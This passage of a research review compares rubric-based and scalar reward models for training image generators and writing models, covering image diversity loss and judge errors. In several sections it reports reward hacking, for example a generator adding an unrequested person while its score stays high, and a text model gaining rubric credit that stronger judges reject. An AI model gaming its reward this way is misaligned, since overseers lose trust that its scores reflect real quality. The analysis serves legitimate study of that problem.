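Kao and colleagues compared their learned rules with the scalar reward model HPSv3 by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each, using Qwen3-VL-8B to apply the rules. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person to the picture, while the one trained on the rules showed only the hat and the snowball. HPSv3 still scored the picture with the person highly. Under the rules, it scored well on surface quality but poorly on prompt details and structure.

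Kao and colleagues picked this example to illustrate reward hacking, so it can't show how common the problem is. Their benchmark results are broader. TIIF and UniGenBench++ measure how well images follow instructions, with a short and a long version of each prompt. All the rewards in this table come from HPSv3 or from pairs in its training collection.

| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
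|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules with equal weights | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Rules with learned weights | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training on HPSv3 made the generator worse at following instructions on one benchmark and better on the other, while training on either list of rules improved it on both. The equal-weight rules come from an older method, which also has a model explain people's choices but doesn't fit the rules to them. They did nearly as well as the fitted rules in three of the four columns, so most of the advantage over HPSv3 seems to come from having written rules at all.

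These tests check for neglect of the prompt's content, a known fault of scalar models. Most of Kao and colleagues' rules are about content, realism and defects, so a generator trained on them is likely to do well here. If it had learned to exploit the rules in some other way, such as by covering every surface in fine texture, neither benchmark would be a good way to detect it.

### A rubric for content and a learned model for looks

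WeChat Vision's *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) describes an image generator for WeChat's consumer services. The team trained it to make images from text using four separate rewards: prompt-following, aesthetics, rendered text, and naturalness, which penalises plastic-looking textures and other signs of AI generation. The weights depend on the kind of prompt, with aesthetics weighted more heavily for portraits, for example, and rendered text for typography.

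Only the prompt-following reward uses a rubric, which the team modelled on RubricRL. Its criteria cover objects, counts, attributes, positions, actions, requested styles and anything the prompt rules out. A model writes the criteria before any images are generated. The judge then scores all the images for a prompt together, giving evidence for each decision.

The team built the aesthetic reward in two steps. They first trained a judge model to compare two images on composition, lighting, colour harmony, texture and overall appeal. Each training example included the verdict, the visual evidence for it, both images' scores on each dimension, and each dimension's importance. The judge then compared each image with several others made for the same prompt, and the team combined the results into a target score. They trained a second model to predict that score from a single image, and its prediction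 serves as the reward. A detector for deformed objects also contributes, so what the team calls aesthetics includes some technical soundness.

The generator therefore receives a single score for appearance, as it would with HPSv3, but the score comes from a judge trained on named criteria. The description of this reward doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the verdicts. If models did, the reward trains the generator toward their preferences.

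Sibley might have predicted this division, with checkable features in the rubric and a learned eye for the rest. But the team gives a practical reason for the second step, which is that the final model can score an image in one pass. The same team also uses a written checklist for visual quality when it trains the generator to edit existing pictures. The reward for an edit is

r = P × (0.4 + 0.4 C + 0.2 Q),

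where P is how well the edit follows the instruction, C is how well it preserves everything else, and Q is visual quality, all between 0 and 1. A beautiful picture that ignores the instruction gets 0, so good looks can't make up for disobedience as they could in a weighted sum. An edit that is perfect in the other two respects still gets 0.8 if its visual quality is 0.

Feng and colleagues describe two earlier systems that also split the reward, X-Omni and AR-GRPO. Both combine several specialised scores, such as text match, legible writing and realism, with fixed weights. WeLM-Image uses a rubric for one part of such a mixture. Evidence from more developers would be needed to show that using rubrics for content and learned models for appearance has become the usual arrangement.

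### Whether rubrics are harder to hack

Tian and colleagues rate the risk of reward hacking as high for PickScore and HPSv3 and low for their own method. They give no measurement to support the low rating, only the argument that their judge model stays frozen during training and always applies the same explicit criteria. But HPSv3 also stayed fixed while Kao and colleagues' generator learned to raise its score by adding an extra person. A fixed judge is easier to exploit in one respect, because a trick that works once will keep working.

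Some of a judge's faults are hard for a generator to exploit. For example, the judge's sensitivity to the order of the images makes the reward noisier, but as long as the order is unrelated to what the images look like, a generator can't learn to make images that benefit from it.

The best evidence that training on rubrics produces images people like is a human preference study by Kao and colleagues. For each of 20 prompts, 30 people chose among four images, one from the original generator and one each from versions trained on a scalar model, on equal-weight rules and on the learned rules. The version trained on the learned rules won 44.8% of the votes, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error of about four points apparently treats the 600 votes as independent. With only 20 prompts, the result for a new set of prompts could differ by more than that.

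Feng and colleagues also asked people to pick the best image for each of 100 prompts, and RubricRL's images won most often. However, as described, the instructions included following the rubrics as well as the prompt, which would favour the generator trained on rubrics. Neither vote separated how good an image looked from how well it followed the prompt, so the extra votes may have gone to images that just contained what the prompt asked for.

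The evidence for Tian and colleagues' generators consists of benchmark scores and sample images. GPT-5 scores one of the image-editing benchmarks and was also the training judge for one version of the editing model. This overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since that version scored 7.72 and the version trained with Gemini as the judge scored 7.85.

All of these studies come from developers of rubric rewards, and the failures they document are mostly mistakes by the judge. Feng and colleagues found that their judge, o4-mini, miscounts objects in messy pictures, such as overlapping zebras or intertwined bicycles. They blame this miscounting for a result on the weakest of their four generators, where training raised the overall GenEval score from 0.52 to 0.60 but left the counting score at 0.25. They give the same explanation for a fall from 84 to 68 in a DPG-Bench category with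 many counting questions. The explanation is less convincing for that category, because five of the six other rewards lowered the score by 12 to 17 points without using o4-mini as a judge.

People who checked o4-mini's answers agreed with 94.8% of them, although they saw each answer before judging it. Even if 94.8% of the answers are correct, about 41% of images will have at least one wrong mark across the ten items, assuming mistakes are independent. Images that gain from a mistake tend to score higher than equally good ones in their group, and training then favours them.

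A checklist can also fail because it lacks an item. One for the hat and the snowball might require one chef's hat, a conical shape, a spherical snowball, the hat behind the snowball, and sharp focus. A picture with an added person could pass every item. RubricRL does suggest an item on whether the other objects in a scene are appropriate, but a person in the snow near a hat is not obviously inappropriate. The rubric would catch the added person only if its author had thought to check for unrequested people.

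The form of a judge's score also matters. Kao and colleagues use the probability of a "yes", which can keep rising after an image meets an item, so a generator can gain a little more from ever finer skin pores. RubricRL scores each item 1 or 0, so an image that already passes gains nothing from more of the same. Feng and colleagues found that these binary scores worked better on GenEval than graded ones (0.85 against 0.82), though they add that graded scores can help with subtler qualities such as colour.

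Defenders of rubrics reply that people can at least see what a rubric rewards. The WeChat team tracks pass rates separately for each kind of criterion, so it can notice when a rare kind keeps failing even as common ones improve. It then adds more training prompts of the kind that fail. A developer who notices that a model's images include people the prompt didn't request can add a criterion against this the same day. Fixing the same problem in HPSv3 would mean collecting new preference pairs and retraining HPSv3 on them.

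Developers can also revise the criteria as the generator changes. Kao and colleagues mention OnlineRubrics, a method for language models that updates the criteria during training so that they don't become outdated. Their own rules stay fixed during training, and they acknowledge that the rules' weights may not suit prompts unlike the original ones, such as those for highly stylised images. Since their method needs only 256 preference pairs, they suggest refitting the weights on a small new sample. Refitting could also work when the generator's output has changed during training, provided that people judge its latest images.

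Both replies assume that someone will notice what has gone wrong and be able to describe it. That is easy when a picture has an extra person or is missing a zebra. If the pictures have slowly become bland, people may stop choosing them long before anyone can say what to add to the rubric.

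## Whether training on criteria makes images look alike

Blandness is easier to see in a set of pictures than in any one of them. A user who asks a generator for a photo of a cute young woman may be satisfied with a pleasant, well-lit face. If she asks eight times and gets almost the same face from the same angle, she will probably want a different generator. Scoring each image by itself doesn't address this problem, because the eighth copy gets as high a reward as the first.

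### How a small lead takes over

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the process with an equation from the study of evolution. They divide the images a generator makes for one prompt into styles, where a style can also be a composition or a kind of lighting. If style k has a share wₖ of the images and an average reward rₖ, training changes its share at the rate

dwₖ/dt = wₖ (rₖ − r̄),

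where r̄ is the average reward over all the images. A style grows if it scores above average, and as it spreads it raises the average, so styles that were once above it can fall below.

Suppose half of a generator's images of lemons are oil paintings and half are woodcuts, and a judge model gives the oil paintings 0.6 on average and the woodcuts 0.5. As the generator trains on these scores, the ratio of oil paintings to woodcuts grows as e^(0.1t), where t is the amount of training. Oil paintings make up 88% of the images at t = 20 and 99% at t = 50. By then the woodcuts have nearly disappeared, although they are as good as before and the judge never scored them badly.

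The equation leaves out the step in which Flow-GRPO divides the scores in a group by their spread. If only style affects the scores, that step makes a lead of 0.01 count as much as a lead of 0.1. If the scores also vary for other reasons, a small lead matters less. The equation correctly implies that this kind of training can't make a style more common if the generator never produces it, however well that style would score.

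The KL penalty slows the takeover. The optimum weights each style by e^(reward/β), which gives 73% oil paintings and 27% woodcuts when β is 0.1, and 99% and 1% when β is 0.02. Training without a penalty reaches the same splits at t = 10 and t = 50, so in this simple model stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.

The same arithmetic applies to minority tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer the oil painting and 40% the woodcut. A scalar reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the oil painting higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 1, the generator would make 60% oil paintings, in line with people's preferences. With β at 0.1, it would make 98% oil paintings and fewer than 2% woodcuts, even though 40% of people prefer the woodcut.

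### Measured losses

Researchers usually measure variety by making several images for one prompt, having a model estimate how different each pair looks, and averaging the estimates. DreamSim, a model built to match people's judgments of similarity, is a common choice. The Vendi score instead estimates how many different images a set effectively contains, so ten identical images score 1 and ten with nothing in common score 10. Both measures count any difference as variety, including defects, so they mean little without a separate check on quality.

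Liu, Huang and colleagues trained two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, using the scalar reward models PickScore and HPSv3. The images became less varied as training went on, but more slowly with their own method, DiverseGRPO, than with Flow-GRPO. By the end, average DreamSim distances were 14 to 19% higher with DiverseGRPO. But they ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, because the penalty slows the rise in quality. The main results also leave out the generators as they were before this training, so they show how much more variety DiverseGRPO kept than Flow-GRPO, but not how much was lost under either method.

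In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) include the untrained generator in their comparison. They built DivGenBench, a test of 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts, and kinds of colour and lighting. One prompt asks for a Rococo painting of a silver fire hydrant. They trained FLUX.1-dev on the scalar model HPSv2.1, sometimes together with CLIP, using DanceGRPO, which is similar to Flow-GRPO, and their own method, D2-Align.

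| Training | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
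| D2-Align, HPSv2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Chen and colleagues measure style coverage by matching each generated picture to the real painting closest to it in style and estimating how much of a large collection of paintings the generator would eventually reach. A score of 1 would mean that the generated pictures cover as wide a range of styles as a sample of real paintings. Training with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2.1 as the only reward, cut coverage by three quarters.

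People noticed the difference too. Twenty evaluators compared sets of images from five generators and chose the set that best showed the requested variety without repetition. For colour and lighting, they chose sets from the untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time and sets from the Flow-GRPO version 7.7% of the time.

DivGenBench and the average distance between images measure different things. Most DivGenBench prompts specify the variation, such as a Rococo hydrant or a Cubist hydrant, so a low score means the generator makes the two look alike, which is partly a failure to follow the prompt. A generator could do well on the style prompts and still give everyone who types "three lemons" the same picture, because only the layout score compares images made for the same prompt.

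### The reward and the training method

In the growth equation, the reward sets the gap between styles, and the training method determines how much that gap changes their shares. Without a gap, the shares stay the same however long training lasts, and even a large gap changes them only slightly if there is very little training.

Changing only the reward changes how varied the images are. When Liu, Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, the average DreamSim distance was 0.163 with HPSv3 as the reward and 0.128 with PickScore. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding CLIP to the reward tripled Flow-GRPO's style coverage. With DanceGRPO, it made the images more varied in faces, layout and tone but slightly less varied in style.

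The training method also affects how varied the images are. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. Each method had a limited number of scores from the predictor and a penalty on drift. An earlier method, SEIKO, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 with a DreamSim variety of 0.24. Their own method, SQDF, reached a similar score, 7.87, with more than twice the variety, 0.53.

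The first steps of making an image may partly explain the loss of variety. These generators start from random noise and remove it gradually. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety, and that the usual KL penalty is weakest there. DiverseGRPO therefore restrains the early steps strongly and leaves the later ones free. SQDF also protects the early steps, by giving them less weight in training, and without this its images became much less varied. The two papers give nearly opposite reasons, however. Kang and colleagues reduced the weight in SQDF because they think early steps have little influence on the finished image.

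In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) give the clearest example of training on a reward with little or no loss of variety. They left the generator, SDXL-Turbo, unchanged and trained a small addition that adjusts the starting noise to get higher-scoring images. They made eight images for each of 100 new prompts. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, the images kept 99.2% of the original variety on one distance measure and 99.7% on another. With ImageReward, variety rose by about 5%.

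This shows that optimising an aesthetic score doesn't have to make images alike. But the score rose only from 6.12 to 6.18, while Kang and colleagues raised a different generator's score to nearly 7.9 on the same predictor. The growth equation also predicts little loss of diversity from such a small change. The gain with ImageReward was larger, from 0.97 to 1.20, so small gains don't fully explain the result. Kim and colleagues also compared only images made for the same prompt. If the adjustment had given every picture the same warm glow, the distances between them might hardly have changed.

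Reward hacking can also occur when developers leave the generator unchanged and instead search for better starting noise for each image. Hwang and Sung (2026) explain in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* that this noise can drift until it no longer resembles the random noise the generator learned from. The generator may then produce unrealistic pictures that score highly.

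### Sameness that comes before the reward

FLUX covered less than a fifth of the range of real paintings before Chen and colleagues trained it, so their training can't have caused the narrow range. The cause might be earlier tuning by FLUX's developers or the training data. If nearly every photograph of a lemon in the data shows it on a wooden table, the generator will probably put lemons on wooden tables whatever the reward.

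Prompts can also make images alike. Many people type short requests, and some services have a language model expand them before sending them to the generator. If the language model adds "cinematic lighting, highly detailed" every time, the pictures will share a look even if the generator could make many others. Pictures can also become alike when one model captions a picture, another draws a new picture from the caption, and the process repeats. The generator replaces any detail missing from the caption with whatever it usually draws. After enough rounds, very different pictures may end up as the same few stock scenes, even though no one rewarded those scenes.

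A user who notices that pictures online increasingly look alike is seeing the combined effects of all these causes. To find out what a reward contributed, researchers have to compare the same generator before and after training, with the same prompts and settings, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Requests for pictures that aren't pretty

People sometimes want an ugly picture, such as a garish one for satire or a blurred street scene that suggests speed. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models give such pictures credit when the prompt asks for them. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each asked for two to four effects that people usually consider faults, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Generators made one image from each original caption and another from the rewritten one. The reward models then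 had to pick the image that matched the rewritten caption. A large judge model, whose verdicts agreed well with people's, supplied the correct answers.

| Model | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 |
| CLIP | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |

BLIP and CLIP both match images with text, and neither was trained on people's preferences. Several of the other models were built from them and did worse, so the preference training, not the difficulty of the prompts, probably caused the lower scores. HPSv3 performed worse than random guessing.

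Guo and colleagues got a similar result with emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, then asked models to pick the unhappy version. HPSv3 picked it 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP picked it at least 79% of the time. HPSv3 also scored Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, compared with 10 to 15 for typical attractive AI images.

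Generators trained on such rewards tend not to follow these requests. The next table uses HPSv3's scores to measure conventional prettiness. A generator that follows the requests should score much lower on the rewritten prompts than on the originals.

| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for "faults" |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 |
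| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

The trained version of FLUX made its pictures only slightly less pretty when asked. In about 64% of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the ordinary picture did. The evidence against PickScore is weaker. The generator trained on it softened the requested effects but didn't fail significantly more often than the untrained generator.

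If most people want attractive pictures, a generator can reasonably make them when the prompt leaves the matter open, but Guo and colleagues tested explicit requests for unattractive ones. Nano Banana made conventionally attractive pictures for ordinary prompts and unattractive ones on request, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between the two. Guo and colleagues also argue that users will gradually adapt their taste to what generators produce, which they call "reversed alignment", but their experiments don't test this.

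### Whether rubrics narrow images less

Feng and colleagues offer RubricRL as an alternative to scalar models, but it also gives each image a single number, so the same growth equation applies. The gap between styles could differ, though.

Images in different styles can score equally on some rubric items. An oil painting and a woodcut can both show three lemons, and a judge model that recognised balance as Kulka does would give his canal scene, portrait and still life full marks for it. Yes-or-no items also stop training from favouring any style once every image in a group passes them all, whereas a scalar model nearly always gives the images different scores, which leaves training a difference to reward.

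Other items favour one style from the start. Suppose "the lighting is cinematic" has a weight of 0.2, and the judge gives dark, dramatically lit pictures 0.9 and evenly lit ones 0.4. This item then puts the dramatic pictures 0.1 ahead, the same lead the oil paintings had over the woodcuts. Items on technical quality can also favour a style. RubricRL's soccer checklist includes realistic lighting, so a cartoon of the cat and dog would lose points.

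Criteria that don't mention style can still favour one if the judge recognises content more reliably in that style. If the judge recognises the three lemons in 99% of oil paintings but only 90% of woodcuts, and the lemon item has a weight of 0.4, oil paintings score 0.036 higher on average. At t = 50, they would make up 86% of the images.

Writing a new rubric for each prompt should help keep images for different prompts distinct, since a nursery poster and a Dutch still life no longer have to meet the same standard. But it may also make the images for any one prompt more alike. If someone asks only for three lemons and the model writing the rubric adds "soft window light", every picture will tend to have that light.

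Guo and colleagues took the "faults" in their test from the labelling guidelines for VisionReward, a reward model that scores images on named qualities such as lighting, colour and detail and then combines the scores. The guidelines describe what counts as bad on each quality, so a judge that applied them regardless of the prompt would mark down every picture Guo and colleagues asked for. Naming the criteria makes this problem easier to see and correct, but it doesn't make the criteria less conventional.

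Nobody seems to have trained the same generator once on a rubric and once on a scalar model, then compared the variety of the images. Kao and colleagues came close when they trained generators on HPSv3 and on written rules, but they compared only prompt-following and people's votes. Measuring DreamSim distances and DivGenBench scores for generators like these would be a fairly easy next step. The comparison would be fair only if people liked both sets of images about equally, because a generator that training has changed less will usually have kept more of its variety.

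### Remedies and their cost in quality

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty. This usually reduces the gain in reward, but a small penalty can increase it. When Kim and colleagues trained their noise adjustment on ImageReward, the reward rose by 0.19 with no penalty, 0.25 with a penalty weight of 0.01, and 0.01 with a weight of 1. Chen and colleagues write that developers have to find a good weight by trial and error.

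Another approach is to reward rarity. DiverseGRPO sorts the images for a prompt into clusters that look alike and gives each image a bonus of

0.7 × √(N / n),

where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in that image's cluster. During training, for example, the generator happened to produce an elephant seen from the side. The bonus helped this view survive, and the generator was still making side views later on.

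*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) instead scales the reward down in crowded regions, so that images appear in proportion to their reward. The oil paintings and woodcuts, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, would settle at 55% and 45% of the images. DiverseGRPO's bonus would hold them at almost the same split. The scaling method's developers used it to train language models that rewrite prompts for an image generator. It made both the prompts and the images more varied, and the images still matched the original requests.

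However, producing images in proportion to reward requires a reward with a meaningful zero. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing in ordinary training, but under this method it would move the split to nearly 50–50. A rubric total has a meaningful zero, since a score of zero means that the image met none of the criteria. The method may therefore suit rubrics better than Bradley-Terry models, whose scores have no natural zero.

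A bonus for rarity can also reward a flawed image. If one picture in a group of 24 contains a melted jug, it may form a cluster of its own and receive a bonus of 3.4, while the other 23 receive about 0.7 each. The larger bonus may outweigh the judge's low score, depending on the scale of the quality reward. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) notes that existing methods for increasing variety can lower image quality.

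That paper proposes scoring each image on several target styles and keeping the scores separate, instead of adding them up as a rubric would. A set of images then scores well if it includes a good example of each style. In a simple simulation, this moved the output towards all the target styles, while a reward for one style concentrated the output on that style. This is a promising use for written criteria because a developer could list the kinds of picture a set should include, although the method would not protect styles missing from the list.

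Chen and colleagues correct the reward itself. They noticed that the reward model HPSv2.1 gives glossy, over-rendered images high scores even when the prompt asks for minimalism, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy image's score. HPSv2.1 turns the prompt and the image into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Their method, D2-Align, first learns a fixed shift in the prompt's numbers, using images the generator made before training on this reward. It then trains the generator on the shifted score.

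The resulting generator was more varied than the original on all four DivGenBench measures. Its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.343, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.367. But the 20 people who compared five generators on 100 prompts liked its images more, choosing them 48.2% of the time. Some of the variety may have survived because Chen and colleagues trained this generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the Flow-GRPO version. They report that the correction also helped when they added it to DanceGRPO, which suggests that shorter training isn't the whole explanation.

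*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys several other remedies. DRIFT reportedly increases variety by 9 to 43% without reducing how well images match people's preferences or requests. DisCo penalises similar faces in pictures of several people, which raised the share of distinct faces from below 50% to 98.6%. A narrow remedy like DisCo is easier to check, since anyone can see whether two people in a picture have the same face.

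Researchers usually measure quality with scalar reward models, which makes it hard to tell how much most of these remedies reduce it. DiverseGRPO, for example, matched or slightly beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore, ImageReward and a third model of the same kind. If such models give unconventional pictures lower scores, a method that restores real variety will appear to lower quality, while one that varies only faces and camera angles within the same polished look will not. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having people vote, but the voters chose the best single picture for each prompt. A designer who wants eight different ideas for a poster might accept a slightly worse average picture in exchange for more variety.

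## Criteria and rewards for creative writing

Rubrics may suit stories better than pictures, because the criteria and the work both consist of words. A judge model can quote the sentence that breaks a rule, and a text generator can take the rules as input. But originality matters more in fiction. A clear photograph of three lemons is still useful if a thousand others look like it, while a twist ending is much less effective once readers have seen it in another story.

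### Building a rubric for each request

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to write, using a separate rubric for each request. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, built each rubric in three steps.

1. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities that a good response would have. At least half must be specific to the request.
2. It merges the ones that overlap and drops minor ones, leaving five to eight.
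3. For each remaining quality it describes five to eight levels, from clear failure to full success. Each level covers two points, so the top mark is between 10 and 16.

Qwen3-32B then scores each text, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available:

r = (s₁ + … + s_K) / (m₁ + … + m_K),

where s is the score on a quality and m its top mark. Nobody chooses the weights. A quality with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, so if the model happens to describe more levels of pacing than of voice, pacing matters more.

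The writing model also receives the rubric with each request, both during training and afterwards, when another small model supplies it. The writing model first learns to imitate the text that scores highest on the rubric out of five by Qwen3-32B, and then trains with reinforcement learning. The table shows the smaller writing model's scores on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 requests in six fields, as graded by a critic model built for that benchmark.

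| Training | All fields | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without a rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, rubric written in one step | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, rubric written in three steps | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

About three quarters of the overall gain came from better texts to imitate and from reading the criteria, before the rubric was used as a reward. The reward added 0.047 overall, and more in literature and art. How the model wrote the rubric also mattered, since imitation with one-step rubrics did no better than imitation without rubrics.

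Four experts, who didn't know which model had written each text, also scored the results. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller writer and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. This is good evidence that the gains weren't just errors in the critic model's scoring. But the experts applied the benchmark's criteria, so their scores show that the texts met those criteria better, not that readers would prefer them. The paper doesn't report how closely the experts agreed. When three other judge models scored seven writers, including both versions of Writer-R1, each judge gave every writer its lowest scores in literature and art.

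### Criteria that every draft already meets

As a writer improves, some criteria stop telling its drafts apart. Suppose a rubric for a ghost story asks for a haunted theatre and a final reveal, and all eight drafts in a group have both. The drafts tie on these items, which therefore no longer affect training. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace such items while training continues. (They are a different group from the Tian and colleagues who developed *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.)

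When all eight drafts get full marks on an item, GPT-5.4 compares the drafts and proposes a replacement item about a difference between them that the remaining items don't cover. It can replace up to three items at a time. The judge model rescores the same drafts on the new items, and everything else stays the same. Items that every draft fails are also kept, because they may describe something the writer still has to learn.

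In one case, all eight scripts contained the required elements, so the new item tested whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left its supernatural events unexplained.

The researchers trained a small model to write video scripts and had GPT-5.4 score scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures.

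| Reward | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| Replacement items that describe strengths | 74.0 |
| Replacement items of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacement items that describe faults | 75.8 |

GPT-5.4 both wrote the new items and scored the final scripts, which could have favoured RARE. However, Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from the fault-based version to those from fixed rubrics. The human judges, five doctoral students in computer science rather than screenwriters, agreed by 38 pairs to 13, with nine ties or unresolved cases. On WritingBench, the fault-based version scored only slightly higher than fixed rubrics, at 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10.

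Kulka's view that faults are easier to state in advance than merits may help explain why items about faults worked best. Such items also let the writer choose how to fix the fault. The ghost script, for example, could have explained its clues in many ways.

These results suggest that a fixed list mostly captures the weaknesses a model had when the list was written. New items can also become too easy to distinguish between scripts. Of the 846 that the researchers followed into the second round of training, 24.5% had reached the point where all eight scripts got full marks. A particularist could take this as a sign that the list never ends. But the twelve measures used for testing never changed and still showed the improvement, so a fixed list can remain useful for measuring quality after it stops being useful for training.

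### Scoring higher and writing worse

The clearest evidence of rubric hacking in open-ended text comes from medical and scientific answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using a rubric for each question. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the training judge's marks.

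With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. When the model began to earn credit for a criterion on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected that new credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. A common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of new credits on medical questions, and the share did not grow.

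A better judge didn't solve the other problem, the rubric itself. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. Models made all these comparisons, although the panel's marks on individual criteria matched human experts' marks about as well as experts usually match one another.

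A story rubric could fail in the same way. If it rewards sensory detail, subplots and a clear theme, a model can keep adding them until the story is overloaded. RARE partly remedies this by looking for faults in the current drafts, so nobody has to list them all beforehand. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies judge errors more directly, by planting known biases in a judge to detect when a model begins to exploit them.

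### Expert readers, general readers and judge models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by language models with passages by writers trained in American master's programmes in creative writing. Each passage imitated one of 50 well-known authors in at most 450 words. The readers were 28 people with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated members of the public, and they didn't know who had written each passage. Some of the model passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and a few examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on one author's complete works.

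| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the instructed model for quality | 27% | 57% |
| Agreement with one another (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose the author-trained model for quality | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement with one another (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The percentages in the first row are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The trained readers agreed moderately and the general readers hardly at all, much like the poets and students who rated science-fiction haiku. A reward fitted to the general readers' choices would have favoured the instructed models' prose, which the trained readers mostly rejected.

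Both groups favored the models' writing after further training on one author's books, even though nobody had written down what made the author good. This is some of the best evidence for Kant's view that taste needs examples more than precepts. But the task was imitation, so the result shows little about originality. The instructed models also date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

Judge models have often matched experts poorly. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which experts rated stories for creativity. The experts' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.41, and the scores of three models of the time had almost no correlation with theirs. Models predict popular taste better. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best general-purpose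 judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people's preferences 73% of the time, and reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%.

A bias towards model prose is a more serious fault in a judge used for training. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on nine of eleven dimensions and slightly preferred the AI stories on the other two. The judge model gave every AI story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality, value and creativity, so training on those scores would teach a model nothing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar bias in academic literature reviews, where experts ranked human drafts first but the judge model ranked them far below GPT-5.2's.

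### How alike model stories are

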